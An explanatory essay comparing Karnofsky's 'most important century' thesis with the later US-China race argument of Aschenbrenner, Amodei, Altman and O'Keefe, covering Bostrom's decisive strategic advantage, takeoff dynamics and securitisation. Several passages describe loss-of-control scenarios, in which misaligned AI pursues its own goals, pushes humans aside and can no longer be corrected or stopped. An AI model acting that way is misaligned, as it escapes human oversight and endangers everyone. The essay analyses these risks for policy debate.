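# How the case for a most important century became a race between the United States and China

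## What did the most important century thesis say about rivalry between nations?

The most important century thesis is the claim that this century could shape humanity's long-run future more than any earlier period did, through the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Holden Karnofsky set out the best-known version in a 2021 series on his blog, Cold Takes. He had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and then Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking organisation. He later joined the AI company Anthropic, according to the podcast page *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*. The 2021 series was about humanity as a whole, including everyone who might live in the distant future.

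A later argument with similar stakes, the race argument, holds that whoever builds superintelligence first gains a decisive advantage, so the United States must get there before China. Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, dates its rise to 2024 and attributes it mostly to two essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote of "a decisive economic and military advantage" in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also had a link to the earlier argument, since Karnofsky had listed him among the three people whose discussions had most influenced his own thinking. But rivalry between nations had a much smaller and rather different place in the 2021 series.

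### An argument about automated science

The series rests on a theory of economic growth. In his summary, *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky describes a loop that drove the economy for most of history. More resources supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. In his toy example, eight ideas each multiply the food supply by 1.5, so eight units of food become about 205 (8 × 1.5⁸). That feeds 205 people, who have 205 ideas of their own. Growth in such an economy keeps accelerating. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when people who grew richer stopped having more children. Since then, extra resources have mostly made people richer rather than more numerous, and the supply of ideas has not exploded.

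AI could close the loop again if it could do all the key work humans now do to advance science and technology. Karnofsky calls such AI PASTA, or Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. More resources would then buy more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, which would yield more resources. In a standard growth model, this loop sends productivity to infinity within the century. The infinity need not be taken literally. Karnofsky's point is that centuries of change could arrive within a few years or decades, until science and technology reached their limits.

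Later writers mostly dropped PASTA in favour of other terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every cognitive field. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI, so it is a special case of Karnofsky's loop where the ideas are about AI. PASTA and AGI overlap but are not identical. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky suggested that AI might take a scientist's job before a teacher's or a doctor's, because regulators and customers may insist on a human in the classroom or clinic but have less say over what happens in a laboratory.

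His case for this century relied on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. He estimated that no AI model up to 2021 had been even 1% as big as a human brain, measured in computations performed. He expected that by 2100 developers could afford to train brain-sized models on extremely difficult tasks, and perhaps to run as many computations as all animal brains have performed during evolution. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

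For this century to be the most important one, the effects of fast progress have to last, and this is the most speculative step in the argument. Karnofsky gives the example of "digital people", conscious minds made of software that others could copy, run at different speeds or reset. A civilisation of such people could spread through the galaxy, so far more lives could be at stake than there are people alive today. It could also be extraordinarily stable. So far, dictators have grown old and died, and new technology has kept disrupting those in power, but at the limits of technology neither need happen. Little is known about how likely such a lock-in is. When his interviewer asked for the odds, given an explosion in technology, Karnofsky answered "a quarter, a third, a half, something like that".

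He thought the best objection to the argument was that one step in research might still need humans, or experiments that can't be sped up, and that this step would delay everything else. He answered that the loop does not require automating the whole economy. AI systems that design better chips and solar panels, with robots to build them, might be enough.

### The decisive strategic advantage

The argument so far leaves open who would benefit. The idea that one party could come out of an intelligence explosion far ahead of everybody else is older than Karnofsky's series. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the definition that Mateusz quotes, a party has this advantage when its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

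Bostrom's reasoning begins with speed. He writes the growth of a system's intelligence as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human engineers supply nearly all the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each gain in capability adds to the effort behind the next. In the simplest case, recalcitrance is a constant k and the system devotes all its intelligence I to improving itself, so dI/dt = I/k. The solution is I = Ae^(t/k), which means intelligence grows exponentially and doubles very quickly if k is small.

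The importance of that speed depends on how far apart rivals usually are. About four years separated the American and Soviet fission bombs, and less than a month separated their first human spaceflights. Bostrom concluded that if the takeoff (the passage from roughly human level to far beyond it) lasts only days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. A slower takeoff can have the same result if it speeds up towards the end. For example, a takeoff might take nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If one project has a six-month lead, both will be in the middle of their takeoffs at the same time, and an observer might call it a close race. But the leader will reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

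The "it" in Bostrom's definition is usually a "project", which might be anything from a small team to something on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A state could hold the advantage, since he expected governments to nationalise any project on their territory that came close to a takeoff. His nearest historical comparison is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The AI itself could also hold the advantage and act on goals that nobody intended. In that case, known as loss of control, humans could no longer correct or stop the system, and the country that built it would have gained nothing by being first.

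Bostrom's argument that a fast enough project could dominate the world was disputed straight away. The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing the book on his blog Overcoming Bias, could not see how one small project would out-innovate the rest of the world combined. He argued that being intelligent means having thousands of good mental tools, and that no single discovery improves them all. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry was coming and picturing a lone blacksmith who creates it and then terrorises the town square. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on the same chapter, granted that very fast change could give a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such fast change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

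Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that such an advantage was possible even without a sudden jump. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, he argued, a lead of between four months and three years is worth at least thirty years of nineteenth-century progress, and a "nation/project/AI" that hoards its discoveries might build up such a lead. He put the chance at 30% or more. He later added a note that the argument "made a big mistake". So when Karnofsky wrote, the people who took a decisive strategic advantage most seriously thought it possible under certain conditions, but disagreed about what those were.

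### Talk of a race before 2021

People were discussing national rivalry over AI well before then too. The Foundational Research Institute's *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* (2013) predicted that the American military would at some point confiscate advanced AI from Google or Facebook. A web page about the essay also reproduces a footnote by the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point. He had asked, in effect, whether the government might block the technology as too dangerous. The consensus, which already contained most of the race argument, was that it would not, because a foreign power would then build the technology first, and the risks of a Chinese system would seem far greater than those of an American one.

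In 2017 Vladimir Putin declared that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China set itself the goal of global leadership in AI by 2030. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts both and warns that describing AI development as an arms race misidentifies the real risks and adds new ones.

In an earlier paper from Cambridge, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. They warned that a race could reward developers for cutting corners on safety and governance, and could raise the risk of conflict. They accepted that the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and states had announced ambitions. But they thought researchers had some responsibility for the language they used, and they looked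 for ways to describe the work that would encourage collaboration. Scholars of international relations use the term "securitisation" for a related process, in which an issue is presented as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified.

### Karnofsky's two frames

Karnofsky had argued that the coming decades might settle the long-run future. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, published on September 14, 2021, he asked what people should do about it. He described two ways of looking at the problem, which suggested opposite courses of action.

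The caution frame is concerned with how the transition to advanced AI happens. Karnofsky ranked the possible transitions. Worst is misaligned AI, meaning systems with objectives of their own that push humans aside. Next worst is what he called adversarial technological maturity: several countries or coalitions have advanced AI, each fears that another will lock in its own rule, and all of them expand as fast as they can or go to war. Negotiated limits between countries would be better. Best of all would be enough coordination to put off every irreversible step while people worked out what sort of future they wanted. (The ranking has exceptions. A world run by people who deliberately inflict suffering could be worse than one run by misaligned AI.)

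On this view, it is useful to build trust between the major powers and to push back against hawkish foreign policy. An AI version of the Pugwash conferences, which aim to reduce the risk of military conflict, might help build that trust. It would also help if governments and investors spent less on AI research, and if laboratories thought harder before publishing or scaling up their work.

The competition frame focuses on who develops PASTA first. If "country X" does, its government may make many of the important decisions about what follows, so it matters whether that government is authoritarian, understands the risks, or would use the technology to entrench its own power. People who think they know which countries or companies deserve to lead will want more AI investment and faster progress there. Karnofsky did not name the United States or China, and he said he did not feel great about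 any government when it came to entrenching power.

Each programme can undermine the other. Funding a trusted country's laboratories to work faster leaves less time to make the systems safe, and may lead its rivals to hurry. An agreement to go slowly may leave the decision to whoever ignores it. Karnofsky admitted that the division was too neat, and gave an example that later became important: someone who cares mostly about caution might still want to move fast now, so that one country gains a large enough lead to slow down at the end.

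Karnofsky expected people to overrate competition. He thought that helping the good guys beat the bad guys is more stirring than helping everyone avoid a disaster nobody intended, and that people are too confident about who the good guys are. Speeding up a favoured country's AI is also lucrative and exciting, while restraint is neither. Fear of falling behind a frightening rival comes naturally, but misaligned AI sounds like *The Terminator*. He offered no data for these guesses about psychology, which would explain why the competition frame spreads but not show that it is wrong. His argument against it relied on his ranking of outcomes, in which misaligned AI and an all-out struggle between coalitions are much worse than the rest, and on the claim that rushing makes both more likely.

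How much this should count against competition depends mostly on how hard it is to solve the alignment problem, the problem of building AI systems that do not pursue objectives of their own. If it is very hard, it hardly matters who wins, because a winner that rushed will lose control of its systems. If it is easy, the first country to succeed will probably be able to use what it has built, so it matters a lot which country that is. Karnofsky could not settle how hard the problem is and reported that the specialists couldn't either. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, estimates of the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future ranged from under 5% to over 95%. Karnofsky put "serious weight" on both frames and remained unsure which mattered more.

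National rivalry therefore appears twice in his account, as a reason to care who leads and, in adversarial technological maturity, as a catastrophe second only to misaligned AI. His list of things clearly worth doing includes alignment research, work on the open strategic questions, and helping governments become more thoughtful and inclusive. It does not include helping a particular country get ahead, which "could make things better or worse". He also wanted more people in AI laboratories and governments who would look for the best outcome for the whole world. He contrasted them with people who have the more common goals of making money or ensuring that their home country leads the world in AI research.

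## What did the essays of 2024 argue?

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* on June 4, 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. He had worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He says OpenAI fired him for asking outside experts to comment on a safety research document, which the company considered a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay, so he had a financial interest in some of what he predicted.

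Karnofsky had given transformative AI about an even chance of arriving by 2060. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence by about 2030, and he wrote mainly about which country would have it. His argument runs over 165 pages and has seven premises:

1. By about 2027, AI systems will probably be able to do the work of an AI researcher.
2. They will then take over AI research and make it roughly ten times faster.
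3. Superintelligence will follow within a year, or at most a few years.
4. A country that has superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage over countries that don't.
5. China can compete, and probably will once its leaders understand what is at stake.
6. An authoritarian government with superintelligence could make its rule permanent.
7. The United States and its allies therefore have to get there first, with about two years to spare.

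The conclusion would mostly hold even if the dates were several years later. It would be much weaker if superintelligence gave no decisive advantage, or if China could not build superintelligence.

### From GPT-4 to superintelligence

The forecast for 2027 extends trends already visible. In the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner measures progress by the growth of "effective compute", which treats a more efficient algorithm as if it were extra hardware. He counts that growth in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, each a factor of ten. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, two of OpenAI's language models, raw training compute grew 3,000 to 10,000 times, and better algorithms added another one or two OOMs. In his comparison, that took AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He expected three to six more OOMs by the end of 2027, with a best guess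 of five, which would bring a second jump in ability of about the same size.

That best guess is a little higher than the trends he cites would give. Compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, which together makes four orders of magnitude in four years, or a factor of 10,000. Reaching 100,000 would also require a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he called plausible.

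Aschenbrenner expected further gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing limits that keep a model from using the ability it already has. GPT-4 could not use a computer as an office worker does, or work on a problem on its own for a week. He thought fairly small improvements in training might fix both, and that the result would be more like a remote employee than a chatbot.

He defines AGI narrowly, as a system that could fully automate his own or his friends' jobs. Robots might take longer, and regulation might keep AI out of medicine and law for some time. He admits that his error bars are large, partly because developers were running out of text. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a large public crawl of the web holds only about 30 trillion after removing duplicates. He thinks that if AGI does not arrive within five to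 ten years, it may be a long way off, because spending on computers cannot keep growing so fast. Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare that August, objected that the claim of imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

The next step, in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, is an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers, and that these would soon work at ten or more times human speed. He assumes they would speed up algorithmic progress tenfold rather than a millionfold, because they would have to share a limited supply of compute for their experiments. That would fit a decade of progress at half an order of magnitude a year, or five orders of magnitude in total, into one year.

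One objection is that ideas get harder to find, so that a huge research force might only keep progress going at the old rate. Aschenbrenner, who used to do economic research on this sort of question, answers with a rough calculation. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency A grows as a power of research effort E:

A ∝ Eʳ

Efficiency rose about 100-fold in four years, while research effort at a leading laboratory rose perhaps 10-fold. If efficiency grows as research effort to the power r, then 10ʳ = 100 and r is 2. Whenever r is greater than 1, each efficiency gain lets the laboratory run more additional AI researchers than the next gain of the same size requires, so progress accelerates. But the calculation attributes the whole gain to extra researchers, although laboratories also had far more compute for experiments by the end of those four years. If the extra compute produced much of the gain,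 r is smaller.

The counterargument that Aschenbrenner found most compelling came from a friend, James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the leading laboratories, which would suggest that extra researchers don't speed things up so much. Aschenbrenner also sketches a slower version of events. In 2026 or 2027, AI that is good at engineering but has blind spots elsewhere speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2. A year later, it can do more than 90% of the work and speeds research up at least threefold. The tenfold speed-up comes in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence follows.

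### The military advantage

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of ordinary progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years in reaching superintelligence would be worth 20 or 30 years of technology. He compares such a lead to the American-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition had better sensors, guided munitions and early stealth aircraft, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

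Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though, so the comparison cannot show that a lead of this kind would be decisive against China or Russia. Aschenbrenner thinks it probably would be. He says better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile land-based launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage the missiles before launch, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived. His evidence is thin. He lists weapons that nobody had built and cites Iran's attack on Israel earlier in 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99% of some 300 missiles.

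Like Bostrom, he thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive if the intelligence explosion is fast enough. Superhuman hacking alone might then shut down the rival's armed forces.

### Permanent dictatorship

Karnofsky had worried that advanced technology could make a regime permanent, whoever ran it. Aschenbrenner applies this worry to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a coup. A robotic force would obey whoever controlled it. AI systems could also watch every citizen for signs of dissent and check their loyalty with nearly perfect lie detectors. With such tools, he argues, the CCP could enforce its version of the truth completely.

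Aschenbrenner says he supports democracy because he does not know what the right values are, so he wants institutions that let people disagree and correct mistakes. That is a better reason than national loyalty, but it applies to any government or company with superintelligence, including American ones. He accepts this, writing that the temptation to use such power would be terrible for anyone, and that whoever controls superintelligence could probably overthrow the American government.

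### How China could catch up

In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought China was well behind the United States. He considered its best language models about equal to those of second-tier American laboratories, and he doubted that its leaders had yet grasped what AGI would mean. But he expected them to notice once AI was earning enormous sums and automating software engineering, and he thought China could then catch up.

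The United States already had export controls limiting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad. Aschenbrenner supported them but did not think they would be enough. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, the American chip on which many laboratories had trained their models. Huawei's version cost two or three times as much for the same performance. But he pointed out that an Nvidia chip costs less than 20% of its price to make, and that chips are only 50% to 60% of the cost of a data centre, so a country willing to pay somewhat more could still build very large clusters. Nobody outside China knew how many such chips SMIC could produce, which he called a critical open question.

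He expected electricity to be scarcer than chips for the largest clusters. A trillion-dollar cluster might need 100 gigawatts. Over the previous decade, China had added about as much generating capacity as the entire United States has, while American capacity had hardly grown. He writes in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* that the United States would have to raise its electricity production by tens of percent.

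The quickest way for China to catch up would be theft. A finished AI model is a large file of numbers, known as its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. An intruder could also steal the methods used to train it, some of which could be explained in an hour's conversation. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner estimated that these algorithmic secrets could be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. Export controls, by comparison, perhaps tripled what Chinese laboratories paid for compute. Thousands of people at the American companies had access to the secrets, with almost no background checks. He predicted that the companies would leak key breakthroughs to the CCP within 12 to 24 months, or by the middle of 2026. He most feared that China would steal an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion and use it to start its own.

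He does not think the companies will fix this by themselves. Strict security might slow a laboratory by 10%, and a company that accepted the delay would fall behind its competitors, even though the country would gain. If he is right about theft, faster American progress also speeds up China's until the laboratories are secure. On his premises, racing makes sense only with that security, and he says that trillions of dollars of investment would be wasted if China could copy the result.

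### The lead and the government project

Aschenbrenner wanted the democracies to reach superintelligence about two years before China. This lead would also help with safety, he argued, because a country two years ahead could pause for some months during the intelligence explosion to check its systems, while a country two months ahead would have to rush.

He dismisses a treaty as fanciful. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating by building a few more would have gained little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that cheated could win the race. He proposes offering China a deal later, once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept nonproliferation and safety rules in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would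 interfere in its affairs.

China would have an obvious reason to doubt this offer, since it would be relying on the promise of a country that could, on Aschenbrenner's own account, destroy China's nuclear forces with little harm to itself. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) quotes an interview in which Aschenbrenner listed "whether the CCP survives" among the things at stake in the race. Chinese leaders who read that might well prefer to attempt sabotage. Aschenbrenner sees some of the danger, since one reason he gives for offering the deal is to avoid a last-ditch attack.

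*IV. The Project* predicts that private companies will not stay in charge and that by 2027 or 2028 the American government will be running some form of AGI project. It compares the change to the first weeks of the Covid pandemic, when officials who had dismissed the threat shut down the country and spent trillions of dollars within a month. A frightening demonstration of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories, might prompt a similar reaction. The government would not have to nationalise anything, because the leading companies might "voluntarily" merge their efforts and work for the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, while a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

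Aschenbrenner calls this a forecast and not a recommendation, but he spends much of the chapter arguing for it. He thinks that only the state can protect the weights from Chinese intelligence, and that a chief executive should not command the most powerful weapon in the world. He is less sure that the government would do the job well. He notes that the wartime atomic project began with a committee that gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's leading officials.

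Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries would join the project and pool their talent and supply chains with the United States, much as Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to do with nuclear research in the Quebec Agreement. Countries outside the alliance, including some that are not democracies, would have to give up building their own superintelligence. In return, they would get the peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance would not use superintelligence offensively against them.

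In *V. Parting Thoughts* Aschenbrenner calls his position "AGI realism". Realists, as he describes them, hold that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that it must not mishandle superintelligence. He thinks the people who want to pause AI ignore the authoritarian threat, and that the enthusiasts who want no limits don't really believe in AGI.

### Chips for Peace

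A month later Cullen O'Keefe, another former OpenAI employee and by then research director at the Institute for Law & AI, proposed a coalition with much milder aims. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed that the United States and its allies use their control of the chip supply chain to set rules for everyone. The title comes from "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe did not call for military superiority or give a date for superintelligence.

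The allies had a lot of control over the chip supply. O'Keefe estimated that the United States and its democratic partners contributed more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan made 90% of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML could build the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

Governments that joined would make three commitments. They would regulate their own most advanced AI systems to prevent catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over an AI agent. They would share the benefits, especially with poorer countries. And they would work together to stop outsiders from building dangerous systems, mainly by denying them chips and cloud computing. A central body would write the standards, national governments would enforce them, and inspectors would check that they did. A government that broke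 the rules could lose access to chips.

The sharing is meant to make up for the restrictions. A member might receive cheap access to AI models, its own computing capacity or cash, and O'Keefe wanted the recipients to have a leading part in deciding which. He also saw a risk that a country could leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received.

Most countries could join if they accepted the rules. O'Keefe left open whether membership should be for democracies only, and therefore whether China could be a member. He had a practical reason to consider admitting China, which was trying to build its own chip industry. If it succeeded, the other members could no longer enforce much by withholding chips, and his plan would be seriously weaker unless China had joined. Aschenbrenner had concluded from the same Chinese effort that America should hurry.

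The two also differ about who will build the technology, and Aschenbrenner's forecast is a problem for O'Keefe's proposal. *Chips for Peace* works best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith. O'Keefe conceded that governments might be much less willing to police their own AI projects. If something like Aschenbrenner's Project appeared, the country with the most advanced AI would have to subject a secret defence programme to the rules.

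### Altman's coalition

On July 25, 2024, the Washington Post published *Who will control the future of AI?* by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman argued that either the United States and its allies would develop AI that spread its benefits widely, or authoritarian governments would use AI to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. In an interview the day before, which Axios published as *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he said the democratic world needed "to win here" and complained that Washington was not taking the matter seriously enough.

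Altman wanted the United States to lead in the technology and in setting the rules for it. He warned that if authoritarian governments took the lead, they would spy on their citizens and build new cyberweapons, but he did not predict that the winner would be able to disarm everybody else. His recommendations were closer to ordinary industrial policy than Aschenbrenner's. He said American companies should protect their data centres and models against theft, and the government should help them build many more data centres and power plants. He also wanted the government to settle which chips and AI systems companies may place in which countries, and to work with other nations on international norms.

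Some of these proposals would benefit OpenAI directly, since the company needed data centres and electricity and wanted to sell its products abroad. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described a general undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. Readers therefore have reason to examine the proposals closely, though Aschenbrenner's premises also support better security and more power plants, and he no longer worked for an AI company.

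Altman proposed helping countries that accepted the coalition's democratic principles to build computing capacity, perhaps through an investment fund. He also wanted a continuing dialogue with China, which he thought necessary for any global rules on safety. He did not say what the United States might concede in that dialogue, or how it fitted with his claim that the world had only two options.

### Amodei's entente

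Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is mostly about the good that AI could do in medicine, economic development and other fields. Amodei discussed rivalry in a section on peace and government, where he was noticeably less hopeful. He expected AI to improve health almost automatically, because nearly everyone wants that, but he saw no similar reason for it to favour democracy. AI could improve propaganda and surveillance as easily as medicine, so democracies would have to secure a favourable outcome themselves.

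Amodei suggested an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It would then use AI to achieve military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. This would isolate the remaining adversaries until they preferred giving up the competition and taking the same bargain to resisting a stronger opponent. Amodei, like O'Keefe, compared the offer to "Atoms for Peace".

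Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei would build up strength first and then strike the main bargain with China from a position of superiority. Aschenbrenner would leave the Chinese government alone at home if it stayed out of the race, but Amodei's coalition would promote democracy. Amodei hoped that the coalition's temporary lead could become a lasting one, and he called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The Chinese government would probably find that less attractive than noninterference, since it wants to avoid the collapse of its own ruling communist party.

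Max Tegmark, a physicist who has long campaigned on the risks of AI, wrote in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some people in American and allied circles privately called the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". He thought it was against the United States' own national security interests.

### Amodei in 2026

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he wrote that humanity was entering a "rite of passage" and might not be mature enough for the power it was about to receive. *Machines of Loving Grace* had described a civilisation that had already dealt with the dangers of AI. The new essay was about those dangers, including the risk that somebody would use AI to seize power.

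He still wanted democracies to be ahead, and he emphasized chips even more. He argued that the United States should not sell China chips, chipmaking tools or data centres, which he thought might be the most important measure available. He expected this to hold China back for a few years, and democracies could use some of that time to build their own systems more carefully. He also defended supplying AI to the armed forces and intelligence services of democratic countries, as Anthropic did. He had come close to Aschenbrenner's view of nuclear weapons, though he put it less strongly. He was not confident that they would deter a country with very powerful AI, which might find ways to track submarines or interfere with launch detection systems.

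He also set limits on the democracies, which he compared to an immune system that the body needs but that can also attack it. His rule was that a democracy may use AI for its defence in every way except those that would make it more like its autocratic adversaries. This ruled out mass surveillance of its own citizens and mass propaganda aimed at them. He did not want to rely on existing law to prevent these, because AI makes new abuses practical. For example, a government might lawfully record public conversations, but until now it could not have listened to them all. With AI, it could transcribe every one and work out who disagreed with it.

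Amodei found it harder to set limits on fully autonomous weapons and on AI that plans strategy, since a democracy might need both to defend itself. His main fear about the weapons was that a handful of people could command an army of drones without needing anyone else to cooperate. This applies Aschenbrenner's point about dictators and their soldiers to elected governments. Amodei asked for great caution and strong safeguards here, but not for a ban.

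He hoped that democracies, once they had accepted such limits, could persuade other countries to treat the worst uses of AI as crimes against humanity. He also listed AI companies among those who might seize power, and admitted that this was awkward for the head of one to say. These companies control the data centres, train the most capable models and are in daily contact with millions of users, whom they could try to influence.

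## What changes when a claim about humanity becomes a claim about a nation?

The race argument kept much of Karnofsky's reasoning. In both arguments, AI takes over the work of scientists, progress speeds up enormously, and whoever is in power then might stay in power for a very long time. Both also allow for loss of control over AI. But the two arguments call for different actions by different people. The right-hand column of the table follows Aschenbrenner, who gave the fullest version of the race argument.

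| | Most important century thesis | Race argument |
|---|---|---|
| Whose future is at stake | Everyone's, including people in the distant future | The democracies', and through them everyone else's |
| What counts as failure | Misaligned AI, or coalitions that fight because each fears the other's permanent rule | China reaches superintelligence first, or comes so close that both countries have to rush |
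| Time span | AI arrives this century, and the effects may last as long as civilisation does | Superintelligence arrives by about 2030 and settles whether democracy survives the next century |
| Who should act | Researchers, laboratories and governments, on behalf of the whole world | The American government, American laboratories and their allies |
| What they should do | Work on alignment and strategy, make governments more thoughtful, perhaps slow down | Protect the laboratories, build data centres and power plants, stay about two years ahead |

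Aschenbrenner does care about the rest of humanity. He ends *Parting Thoughts* by asking whether the free world will prevail, and also whether humanity will avoid destroying itself. He thinks an American victory would be best for people everywhere. The United States therefore acts on everyone's behalf in his argument, and for that he needs several premises that Karnofsky could do without:

- Superintelligence gives the first country to build it a decisive strategic advantage.
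- China is trying to get there first, or soon will be, and could succeed.
- The winner keeps control of its AI.
- The American government would use its power well.
- The Chinese government would use the same power much worse.
- Hurrying improves America's chances by enough to justify the danger it adds.

All six could be false and this could still be the most important century.

### Would the winner use its power well?

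Aschenbrenner says little to support the premise about control. In *Parting Thoughts*, he compares superintelligence to an alien species that people cannot yet fully control, but says the dangers are manageable if serious people deal with them.

In the chapter *The Project*, he makes what he calls a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century defender of long-established institutions. The American armed forces could already seize power, he writes, but the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented it for hundreds of years. He trusts those institutions more than the untested arrangements inside AI companies. But if he is right that robotic forces will obey every order, Americans will lose the protection of those generals.

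Even a well-meaning winner might achieve less than it hopes, Conrad Kunadu argues in *National security is not international security* (2025), an essay on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. The United States was at the height of its relative power after the Soviet Union collapsed, but it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. Kunadu fears that a country that used superintelligence to impose safety rules would end up relying on military threats, and that other states would band together against it. Aschenbrenner could answer that the advantage he has in mind is far greater than anything America had in the 1990s, but his case would then depend even more on the decisive strategic advantage.

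Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that China's government would use the power worse, citing the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of a free Hong Kong and the party's designs on Taiwan. He admits that he does not know the party's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone. The party's record is strong evidence of how it would treat the people it already rules and of what it wants from Taiwan, but much weaker evidence of what it would do to Brazil or France.

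Some invented numbers show how much depends on this comparison. Suppose that a controlled American victory is worth 1, loss of control is worth 0, and a controlled Chinese victory is worth B. Let p be the chance that America wins, and c the chance that the winner keeps control of its AI. The expected value is then:

c × [p + (1 − p) × B]

Suppose c is 0.8 and p is 0.6 if nobody hurries, and racing raises p to 0.8 but lowers c to 0.7. If a Chinese victory is as bad as losing control, B is 0 and racing is better, at 0.56 against 0.48. If a Chinese victory is half as good as an American one, B is 0.5 and racing is slightly worse, at 0.63 against 0.64. So two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about racing. The calculation leaves out war, and Aschenbrenner would object that racing need not lower c, because he expects a two-year lead to leave time for safety work.

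### Securing a nation and securing humanity

*‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, describes securitisation theory as an account of how a public problem comes to count as a security problem, and of the commitments and policies that become possible once people collectively accept it as one. An attempt to securitise an issue succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. Scholars call the thing whose survival is said to be in danger the "referent object".

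Gideon Futerman, who applied the theory to Aschenbrenner's work in *Against Aschenbrenner* (July 2024), gives an example. A coal-fired power plant near a border kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country through air pollution, and nobody expects that country to bomb the plant. If a missile from across the border killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a serious option. The theory does not imply that threats are imaginary, and facts make some easier to securitise than others, but the number of deaths does not determine which ones governments treat as matters of security.

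The referent object of security, meaning the thing to be protected, is usually a state. The international relations scholar Nathan Sears asked what happens when it is all of humanity. His *Existential Security* (2020) is about human-made threats that could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to human extinction. He thought that treating these threats as matters of national security could make them worse.

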